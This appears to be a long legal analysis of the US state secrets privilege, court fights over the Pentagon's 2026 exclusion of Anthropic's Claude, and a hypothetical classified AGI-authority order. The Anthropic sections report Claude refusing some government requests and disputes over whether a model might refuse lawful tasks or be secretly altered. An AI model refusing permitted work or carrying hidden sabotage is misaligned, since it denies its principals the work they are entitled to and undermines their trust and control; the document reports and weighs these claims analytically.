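Reading documents in private would have settled little in this case, because the alleged secret was already widely known. The parties disputed the prediction that confirming it would make foreign governments less cooperative. A judge can still ask whether earlier disclosures had that effect, or why testimony with code names was safe before and is dangerous now. Breyer could answer the second question, because the earlier testimony was not for a Polish prosecutor. But the government had never had to show that questions about treatment could not be separated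 from questions about place, and Kagan and Gorsuch had good reason to want a lower court to try separating them.

### An informant in the mosques

The second case began in 2006, when the FBI paid Craig Monteilh to pose as a convert to Islam in Southern California. Over about a year he visited mosques, gyms and community events and recorded nearly everyone he met. His talk of violence alarmed some of them so much that they reported him to the FBI. In 2009 the government revealed during an unrelated prosecution that he had been an informant in a group of investigations called Operation Flex.

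Three Muslim men, including the imam Yassir Fazaga, sued in 2011. Relying largely on Monteilh's sworn declarations, they alleged that his FBI handlers had told him to collect information on Muslims in general. The FBI replied in a public declaration that in Operation Flex it had focused on fewer than 25 people and looked for recruitment and training for terrorism. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, what it had found, and which methods it had used. In 2012 the trial judge, Cormac Carney, dismissed nearly all the claims against the government because the government would need this information to defend itself.

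The Ninth Circuit revived much of the case under section 1806(f) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress wrote in 1978 for disputes over whether electronic surveillance was legal. The section can apply when the government plans to use surveillance evidence, when someone asks a court to suppress it, or when an "aggrieved person" (someone caught up in the surveillance) requests materials about it under another law. If the attorney general swears that disclosure or an adversary hearing would harm national security, the judge "shall, notwithstanding any other law", review the necessary materials in camera and ex parte. The judge then decides "whether the surveillance of the aggrieved person was lawfully authorized and conducted", and may show that person parts of the materials, under security precautions, only if this is necessary for an accurate decision.

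The Ninth Circuit took this to mean that Congress had replaced the privilege in surveillance cases. A judge would read the secret evidence and use it to decide the case, rather than excluding it or dismissing the suit.

In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1806(f) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not displace the state secrets privilege. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, noted that the Act never mentions the privilege and held that Congress must use clear language to limit or abolish it. He also found the privilege compatible with the section 1806(f) procedure, because judges decide different questions under each. Under section 1806(f), a judge decides whether surveillance was legal. When the government claims the privilege, a judge decides whether disclosure would be dangerous, and legally obtained evidence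 can still be safe to disclose.

The plaintiffs had a reasonable argument based on the words "notwithstanding any other law". If the government can keep surveillance records from the judge by claiming the privilege, a person who sues over surveillance can get the review described in section 1806(f) only when the government allows it. Alito's partial answer was that such conflicts would be rare, because the government is usually the party that wants to use the evidence.

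In Fazaga, the Court did not decide whether section 1806(f) applies only to disputes over whether surveillance evidence is admissible, as the government argued. It also did not decide whether the FBI's information was privileged, whether Carney should have dismissed the case, or whether the privilege comes from the Constitution or only from judge-made law.

### *Wikimedia v. NSA* and the hypothetical defence

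The Fourth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about section 1806(f) in a 2021 case brought by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia challenged "upstream" surveillance, in which the NSA collects messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. The government had admitted that the programme existed but had not disclosed which cables it monitored or how.

Wikimedia's expert argued that the foundation's communications were so numerous and widely spread that they crossed every cable carrying internet traffic into and out of the country. If the NSA was monitoring even one of those cables, it was almost certainly copying some of Wikimedia's messages. The government's expert answered that the NSA could in theory filter out Wikimedia's traffic before copying anything, but he did not claim that it did.

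Two of the three judges thought that Wikimedia had enough public evidence to raise a real dispute about whether the NSA had copied its messages, which the Vietnam War protesters in *Halkin* had failed to do. But a different pair of judges upheld the dismissal because the government could not defend itself fully without revealing how the surveillance worked. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz dissented on this point, objecting that a court could now dismiss a suit after minimal review even when the government's only defences were "far-fetched hypotheticals".

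Her objection is strong because the NSA knew whether it filtered out Wikimedia's traffic and could have told the judges in private. If it did not filter out that traffic, the filtering defence was false, and secrecy had not deprived the government of anything it was entitled to use. The majority worried that either answer would expose the NSA's methods, since a ruling that let the suit continue would suggest that the defence had failed. This resembles the difficulty with the Navy's nuclear weapons on Staten Island. The Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal in February 2023.

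The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, took a similar approach that year. Saudi state-owned companies accused Saad Aljabri, a former Saudi intelligence official, of embezzling billions of dollars. He replied that the companies had helped to pay for secret counterterrorism work with the United States. The government was not a party, but it intervened to claim the privilege, and the court upheld the dismissal. It held that a case must end if any attempt to continue would risk or require the disclosure of privileged information. (The privilege can reach intellectual property too. In 2026 a court dismissed a suit over a software patent and copyright.)

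### Checking the defence before dismissal

When *Fazaga* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the judges read the classified declarations and heard argument from the government's lawyers in private. In *Fazaga v. FBI*, decided on 20 December 2024, Judge Marsha Berzon accepted that at least some of the information was privileged. She dismissed the constitutional damages claims against individual agents for reasons unrelated to secrecy, but reversed the dismissal of the religious discrimination claims against the government.

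Carney had reasoned that the government would need secret evidence to defend itself. Berzon thought he should have asked whether that evidence would actually win the case. She adopted the rule from the 2007 appeal in *Horn v. Huddle*, that a defence must be valid and not just plausible, and set out a procedure for applying it:

1. The plaintiffs present their evidence, without using anything privileged.
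2. The government gives the judge the particular secret information that it says would defeat the claim.
3. The judge reads that information in camera and ex parte, and the plaintiffs may submit evidence against the defence as best they can.
4. The judge resolves any factual disputes and dismisses the claim only if the secret information clearly entitles the government to win.

Berzon admitted this was "unorthodox", because a judge would decide disputed facts on evidence that only one side had seen. She thought the alternative was worse, since courts would turn away possibly good claims because of defences nobody had checked. She drew partly on *Molerio*, in which the judges ended the case because they had seen that the FBI's explanation was true.

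The government could also seek dismissal on the ground that continuing the case would expose secrets. Berzon wanted the trial judge to try other precautions first, such as redacted documents, substitutes like those used in criminal trials, or a special master with a security clearance. The government had shown classified material to three levels of courts in this case over more than a decade without a leak. It had also agreed to make most of Monteilh's recordings available, with redactions. Ten more attorneys general had served since Holder made his claim in 2011, so Berzon doubted that every detail still had to be secret. The government had reviewed that claim in 2022 under an updated version of Holder's policy and maintained it.

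### The government's objection

In October 2025 the government asked the Supreme Court to overturn this ruling. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that privileged evidence must be excluded from the case, so a judge cannot use it to decide the merits. Under *Reynolds*, judges should not insist on examining such evidence, even alone in chambers, once they are satisfied that it is privileged. The government added that private review could lead to leaks.

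The government relied heavily on *General Dynamics*, in which the contractors had not needed to prove that the defence blocked by secrecy was valid. It also cited *Tenenbaum v. Simonini*, a 2004 case in which a man alleged that officials had investigated him for spying only because he was Jewish. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the dismissal because the officials could not defend themselves without privileged information, and it did not first decide whether they would have won.

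The plaintiffs replied that the dispute was premature because they had not yet presented their case, and the government might not need any secrets to answer it. In their *Brief in Opposition* (2025), they described private examination of the evidence as only one of several options the Ninth Circuit had offered, and compared it to the private review that judges already carry out under FOIA, the Classified Information Procedures Act and section 1806(f).

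In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, the department answered that these comparisons fail. In a FOIA case, the judge decides only whether a record is properly classified. A prosecutor who doesn't want to risk a secret can drop the charges, but the government cannot drop a civil suit that someone else brought. It might have to protect a secret by paying to settle a worthless claim, a problem much like the graymail that prosecutors faced in the 1970s. The department also dismissed the passage on valid defences in *Horn v. Huddle* as unnecessary to that decision, because Huddle's defence had not depended on secrets.

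The point about civil suits is a good one. Berzon's test is also hard on a government whose secret evidence makes its defence likely but does not clearly establish it. The judge must exclude that evidence and let the suit continue, leaving the government to defend itself without it.

But the government's position is hard to reconcile with a rule of exclusion. If privileged evidence is excluded, as the accident report was in *Reynolds*, one would expect the suit to go on without it. The government instead wanted the suit to end because of what the evidence might prove, without letting a judge check it. *General Dynamics* supports this position less than it first appears to, because it was a contract dispute and neither side got relief. In *Fazaga*, leaving the parties where they started would hurt only the plaintiffs.

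Judges already see a fair amount of secret material when they examine a claim of privilege, as the Ninth Circuit did here. Showing them the underlying evidence adds some risk of a leak, but the government gives no example in its briefs of a judge causing one.

### The informant recants

The Supreme Court did not settle any of this, because the plaintiffs' main witness, Monteilh, had changed his story. Between June and September 2025, after the case had gone back to the trial court, he emailed six statements to the lawyers on both sides. He wrote that his declarations were "50-60% lies" or half-truths and that he had arranged the lawsuit to take revenge on the FBI, which had let him go to prison after his work as an informant. He also accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of knowingly helping him submit false declarations. He now said that Operation Flex had followed specific evidence about particular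 people and had not targeted Muslims as a group.

Monteilh appeared unexpectedly at a hearing on 14 July 2025 and confirmed under oath that he had written the first three statements. The government asked for a prompt investigation and moved to strike his original declarations. At the plaintiffs' request, the trial court paused the case until the Supreme Court had dealt with the government's appeal.

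The government then suggested that, if the justices did not want to decide how the privilege works, they could instead set aside Berzon's ruling and have the trial court look into the recantation. It argued that only Monteilh and the agents knew what the agents had told him to do, so without his declarations the plaintiffs could not show that the FBI had singled them out for their religion. The plaintiffs called the new statements "unsworn letters" and saw no reason to believe them. They said their case also rested on their own knowledge and on other witnesses, but by December they agreed that the trial court should investigate.

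The Court's docket, *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2025), lists the petition for nine of the justices' private conferences before they acted. On 6 April 2026 they vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and ordered the case returned to the trial court to be reconsidered "in light of recent factual developments" and the government's motion to dismiss. They gave no reasons and did not rule on whether a judge must examine a secret defence before dismissing a claim.

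Judge David Carter, who now has the case, refused on 24 August to strike Monteilh's declarations. The Daily Journal's *Judge demands FBI informant appear in court over recanted testimony* (2026) reports that Carter wanted Monteilh to testify under oath in his Santa Ana courtroom before deciding what to believe. He read the Supreme Court's order as requiring a fuller investigation. No later ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

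Carter will find it difficult to decide which of Monteilh's accounts is true. Monteilh either lied in his original sworn declarations or is lying about them now, and he has given a motive for lying in the declarations. His new account matches what the FBI has said publicly since 2011, which might mean that it is true or that he knows what the FBI has said. The FBI's files on why it opened each investigation would probably help most, but they fall within the privilege. The recordings might help, though they are less likely to include the instructions his handlers gave him in private.

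If Carter finds that the plaintiffs cannot support their claim without Monteilh, he can dismiss it for lack of evidence without deciding what to do about the government's secret defence, the question Berzon tried to answer. If he believes the original declarations, or finds other evidence sufficient, he will have to decide that question without Berzon's ruling.

### The deportation flights of 2025

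In 2025 the government claimed the privilege in two cases about deportations to El Salvador. The alleged secrets concerned diplomacy more than weapons or spies. On 15 March President Trump used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. Judge James Boasberg, of the federal district court in Washington, ordered officials to stop the deportations and turn back any planes in the air. The planes went on to El Salvador, where more than 130 of these men were imprisoned.

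In this case, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Boasberg wanted to know whether officials had defied him. He asked when the planes had taken off, left American airspace and landed, and when the men had left American custody. On 24 March the government claimed that the answers were state secrets. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem supported the claim with declarations about harm to foreign relations and future operations. The government also told Boasberg that he already had the facts he needed.

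Boasberg doubted that flight times were state secrets, since officials had publicised the operation themselves. But he did not have to rule on the claim. On 16 April he found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, relying on what was already known. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit set that finding aside in August for reasons unrelated to the privilege. (The Supreme Court had meanwhile lifted his original order because the men should have sued where the government was holding them.)

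The government also sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, to El Salvador on one of the March flights, although an immigration judge had barred his deportation there in 2019. The government admitted the error. On 10 April the Supreme Court upheld the part of an order by Judge Paula Xinis that required officials to "facilitate" his release. Xinis then told officials to answer questions about what they had done to bring him back, and they claimed the state secrets privilege and several other privileges.

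At a hearing on 16 May, Xinis complained that the government had given her hardly any details and was in effect asking her to trust it. The dispute lost most of its importance on 6 June, when the government brought Abrego Garcia back to face criminal charges.

Neither judge made a final ruling on the privilege, so these cases do not show that judges have become stricter, but they do show how *Zubaydah* might apply. Officials had never confirmed the prison in Poland, and Breyer's argument depended on the harm that confirmation would do. That argument is much weaker for deportation flights that officials announced and celebrated, though it could still apply to undisclosed promises to another government. Both judges also had good reason to examine the claim closely, because they needed the information to find out whether officials had obeyed a court order.

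### What a judge must do now

A judge ruling on a privilege claim in late 2026 still applies the *Reynolds* test, and the government still has to persuade her that disclosure would be dangerous. Since *Zubaydah*, she cannot reject the claim just because the information has appeared in the press, and must consider whether the government has confirmed it and whether confirmation would do additional harm. Under *Fazaga*, a procedure Congress has provided for reviewing secret evidence replaces the privilege only if the statute makes that clear.

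If the judge accepts the claim, she excludes the evidence and lets the case continue, unless one of the situations listed in *Jeppesen* requires dismissal. Courts elsewhere use much the same list but disagree about when the loss of a secret defence justifies dismissal. In the D.C. Circuit, a 2007 ruling requires the judge to check that the defence is valid, although the Justice Department disputes how much of that ruling is binding. In the First and Fourth Circuits, a judge can dismiss a case without finding that the defence would have succeeded. In the Ninth Circuit, the rule is uncertain again. *Jeppesen* still allows dismissal there when secrecy deprives the defendant of a "valid defense", but the Supreme Court has vacated the ruling that explained what those words mean.

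## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In the privilege cases, judges mostly argued about which evidence they should look at. In 2026, two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic's AI model as a danger to national security. Anthropic and the public could read the Pentagon's reasons, and the courts disagreed instead about whether the evidence was sound.

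### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

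Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. The Pentagon maintained that the law already limits the military and that a supplier should not add its own veto.

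On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations against the company under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March.

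### Two statutes

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that foreign suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and also covers other agencies. Anthropic needed two lawsuits because challenges under section 4713 can go only to the D.C. Circuit. Those challenges follow the procedure in section 1327, which lets the government file secret evidence.

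| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Findings the official must make | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
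| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless there is an urgent security need |
| Notice to Congress | Must discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Not at issue in the ruling |
| Court | District court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September, by two votes to one |

The definitions explain part of the disagreement. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On that reading, a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She thought the Pentagon's reading would let the department exclude any company it found too difficult to trust.

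That argument is harder to make under section 4713, which does not mention an adversary. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk without intending sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Anthropic objects that the majority's reading requires no evidence of hostility or bad motive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

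Congress presumably chose "any person" over the older statute's "adversary" deliberately, and that favours the majority. But a company arguably manipulates its own product whenever it designs one, so if "manipulate" requires no bad motive, the statute could cover much ordinary software with built-in limits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar worry for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

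### A four-page memorandum

In California the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. He made several claims:

- Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".
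- Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".
- Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations.
- Anthropic had negotiated through the press in an increasingly hostile way, and its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

Lin called the record "slim". Apart from the memorandum and the papers implementing it, the government supported the designation with only a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of these risks, and declarations that Michael wrote for the lawsuit. She found no description of how Anthropic would disable a model or open a back door into it. The claim about an approval role rested on a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them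 in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

Both sides also relied on material from after the decision. The government submitted two declarations by Michael, dated 17 and 24 March, as a fuller explanation of its reasons. Anthropic asked Lin to consider a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, about how the Pentagon receives and runs Claude. It also offered an email from 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

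Lin admitted both. Courts may look outside the record for technical background they need to follow the agency's reasoning, and when there are signs that the agency acted in bad faith. She added that she would have reached the same result without either document. (Her rulings on free speech and due process were not limited to the administrative record in any case.)

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael swore it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In another declaration a week later, he no longer made that claim and discussed only the danger of future updates. When the government asked for judgment, its lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Under *Chenery*, an agency has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, but the government had abandoned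 its main reason.

### What the D.C. Circuit found persuasive

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, saw the evidence differently in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's stated reasons there also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. But Katsas found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk the statute covered.

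He relied on facts about the model that did not depend on Anthropic having access to it after delivery. The company admits building restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

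Lin describes what appear to be some of the same incidents in much less alarming terms. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than Claude Gov, the version made for national security work. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon took an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier as questioning the use of Claude in the military operation. The record did not show whether the executive doubted the model's abilities or objected on moral grounds. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

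A court deferring to the military could reasonably find both incidents worrying. Commanders do not want to discover during an operation that a tool won't carry out an instruction or that its maker disputes their right to use it. But neither incident suggests sabotage, and the one involving disease control is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military system.

### Altering a model and refusing a task

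Much of the disagreement comes from treating two dangers as one. Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running, while Katsas was more concerned that the model might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it.

The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of why it could not interfere with a deployed model. Ramasamy explained that Anthropic hands each model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor and then cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A deployed model is static, so it doesn't drift as new data arrives. Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before approving.

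The remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that this danger could not justify the Pentagon's acting without warning, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. She added that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the model before each installation on prompts that imitate its real work. The government gave no reason to think that these tests would miss a deliberate flaw, and its audit of the existing software had apparently found no such flaw.

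Those findings don't fully address Katsas's point, because a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still refuse a task it was trained to refuse. Anthropic told the court in California that its ban on the two military uses was purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing it. It also says that it trains Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm. Both statements can be true, since a company that can't enforce a particular rule may still produce a model whose general values sometimes lead it to refuse requests the rule forbids.

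Testing should reveal refusals of foreseeable tasks, but it can't cover every situation that might come up in a war. At the argument in May, Katsas said of the model, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also quotes Rao, who called it "a fundamental black box".

The problem with this argument is that it applies to every large AI model. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model, and Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's lack of trust was specific to Anthropic. The majority's best reply is that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was also specific to Anthropic. When a supplier insists on forbidding certain uses, its customer has a particular reason to wonder how the product will handle them.

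Judging by the rulings, neither court had results from tests designed to settle this question. A tester could have given Claude Gov lawful military tasks close to the two prohibited uses and counted how often it refused. A high refusal rate would have supported the exclusion much better than the dispute with the disease control agency did, and a very low rate would have made the Pentagon's uncertainty harder to defend.

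### Deference, timing and motive

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the executive on national security. The D.C. Circuit gave this deference considerable weight on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held in September that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility.

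Judge Karen Henderson joined the April order but dissented in September. At the argument in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she also told the lawyers she saw no evidence of maliciousness despite Michael's best efforts to show it.

Lin deferred less because she did not believe the stated reasons were the real ones. She relied on the census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday, and the formal designation came on Tuesday. The record showed no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that lets an official prefer a result before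 studying the question, but Lin noted that the official in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

She also found several breaches of procedure that a reader of the file could check without any knowledge of AI:

1. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any.
2. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of such measures that section 3252 requires.
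3. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, and argued that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the regulation.

The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was so committed to his decision. Lin replied that better information might have changed his mind.

Whether Michael's friendly email of 4 March is consistent with the designation depends on which danger the Pentagon had in mind. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse lawful tasks, it made sense to keep negotiating, because a new contract might have largely solved the problem. A new contract would not have helped if the fear was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own model. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes whatever the contract provided, so she had good reason to find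 the email inconsistent with the designation. The email is easier to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's decision, which upheld the exclusion mainly because of the danger of refusal.

The courts also looked at different speech in deciding whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. Michael had written that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" raised the risk, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their announcements.

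Lin also reviewed broader measures than the D.C. Circuit, which dealt with an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Her case included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. An intention to punish is easier to see in measures that cover agencies with no security role and private business unrelated to the military.

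### Notice before or after

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it did not see Michael's reasons for the section 3252 designation until after it had sued. Lin held that this violated due process. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's decisions about the People's Mojahedin and on its ruling of 18 August 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under those rulings, an agency must normally give notice and hand over its unclassified evidence before it acts, unless it shows a particular need for haste.

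In her view, notice would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood how Claude works and Anthropic could easily have corrected him. This reasoning is probably the strongest part of her ruling, because the government later dropped the claim about deployed models.

Five weeks after the decision in Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit majority found no violation. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows notice after an exclusion if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

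Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could not have thought the matter so urgent, because it wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. The military might need that long to replace software it depends on, even if it considers the software dangerous, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. But a short exchange of letters before 3 March would hardly have delayed a removal that the Pentagon expected to take 180 days.

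### No classified evidence

Classified evidence appears to have played no part in either case. In California, the government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket. The D.C. Circuit docket, as reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists a four-volume, 422-page public appendix and no filing marked sealed or classified. The Pentagon won without giving the judges secret evidence, though Section 1327 would have allowed it to do so.

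The two rulings therefore can't show how judges would assess a secret judgment about an AI system, or whether they would notice its mistakes. Anthropic had read Michael's memorandum and could answer it line by line. Even if the memorandum had been classified, Lin would have seen how short it was, when Michael wrote it, and that he gave no technical explanation of the supposed back doors. She could also have noticed that Hegseth's letters to Congress were incomplete.

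She would have had much more trouble with the claim that Anthropic could change a model during an operation. That claim seems plausible to anyone used to ordinary software, which companies often update remotely. Ramasamy could explain in detail why it was wrong because he knew what Michael had alleged. A general description of Claude might have given a careful judge the same information, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

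### Rehearing and appeals

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 stands for now. Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 should be set aside, and that a permanent injunction should stop agencies from carrying out the orders of 27 February. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier precedent and with Lin's decision. The argument from Lin's decision is weaker than the others, because a trial judge's reading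 of one statute does not bind an appeals court reading another. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request.

On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December.

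In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from the August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which is free to disagree with the D.C. Circuit and would interpret the narrower statute.

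## Reviewing an AGI authority whose record is mostly classified

The Pentagon defended its exclusion of Anthropic without secret evidence, and no American court is publicly known to have reviewed a classified judgment about an AI system. The following hypothetical case shows how existing law would apply to such a judgment.

### The order and its record

Suppose Congress has created an AGI authority with a five-member board. The president appoints the members but can dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. The board may order a developer to suspend a training run that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose also that the board, without warning, halts a run on which a developer has already spent $2 billion.

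The record has 2,000 pages. The 300 public pages contain the order and its written finding, the minutes of the board's vote, a technical summary that gives conclusions but no results, and the developer's letters. The 1,700 classified pages consist of 900 pages of tests measuring what an early version of the model could do, 500 pages of intelligence about a foreign plan to steal it, and 300 pages in which an AI system run by the authority analyses the test logs.

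The developer sues and makes several kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the developer argues | Can the 300 public pages decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The run is too small to fall under the statute | Yes, almost entirely |
| Procedure | The board gave no notice and considered no narrower order | Mostly, but the reason for haste is classified |
| Facts | The model can't do what the board fears | Hardly at all |
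| Constitutional rights | The board hid its evidence, and acted because the developer had criticised it | Yes on the hidden evidence, only partly on the motive |

Suppose the statute covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the training run exceeds that threshold only if the board includes the computing that another model used to write training data. A judge can decide whether that computing counts by reading the statute, and since *Loper Bright* she need not defer to the board's interpretation. The classified pages would matter only if Congress had let the board define a term itself, such as which capabilities count as dangerous.

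The developer can contest the facts more easily than the groups in the terrorism cases could, because it has the model and can test it. But a court normally won't consider tests run after the order. If the board had given notice, the developer could have put its own results into the record. Objecting to the lack of notice is therefore also the developer's best way to get a fair hearing on the facts.

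### If the government claims the privilege

In the first scenario, the government claims the state secrets privilege over all 1,700 pages and the judge agrees, so neither side can use them. The legal claim goes ahead as before, and so does most of the procedural claim. The board may say that it skipped notice because a theft was imminent, but it can't prove this.

Either side could win the claim about the facts. If the judge treats the privilege purely as a rule of evidence, she reviews the order on the 300 public pages. The developer would then probably win, because a summary with no results is unlikely to survive *State Farm*, and under *Chenery* the government's lawyers can't add new reasons. The government will object that it is losing only because it protected a secret, and will ask her to dismiss the claim because its defence is in the excluded pages. If she agrees, the order stays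 in force although no court has found any evidence that the model is dangerous.

*General Dynamics* would also favour the authority here, because leaving both sides where they were when the lawsuit began would leave the developer's computers idle.

A judge who followed *Horn v. Huddle* and checked the secret defence before dismissing the claim would read the 1,700 pages after all.

### If the judge reads the record alone

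Now assume Congress has included a clause like section 1327, the supply chain provision that lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. The authority files all 2,000 pages. At two minutes a page, the judge needs about 57 hours to read the classified part.

The authority can now prove that it had to act quickly. It also has a strong advantage on the facts, because the judge owes it deference there. Suppose the tests are accurate but concern a version of the model that the developer abandoned in March, after finding that corrupted data had made it behave strangely. The judge would not know what the version number on each page meant. An engineer could explain the mistake in one sentence after seeing a summary that gave only the date of the tests.

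She also can't see what the authority left out. Under a clause worded like section 1327, that might include a memo in which one of its own testers doubted the results.

| Claim | Who wins if the government claims the privilege | Who wins on a secret record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Whoever reads the statute better | The same |
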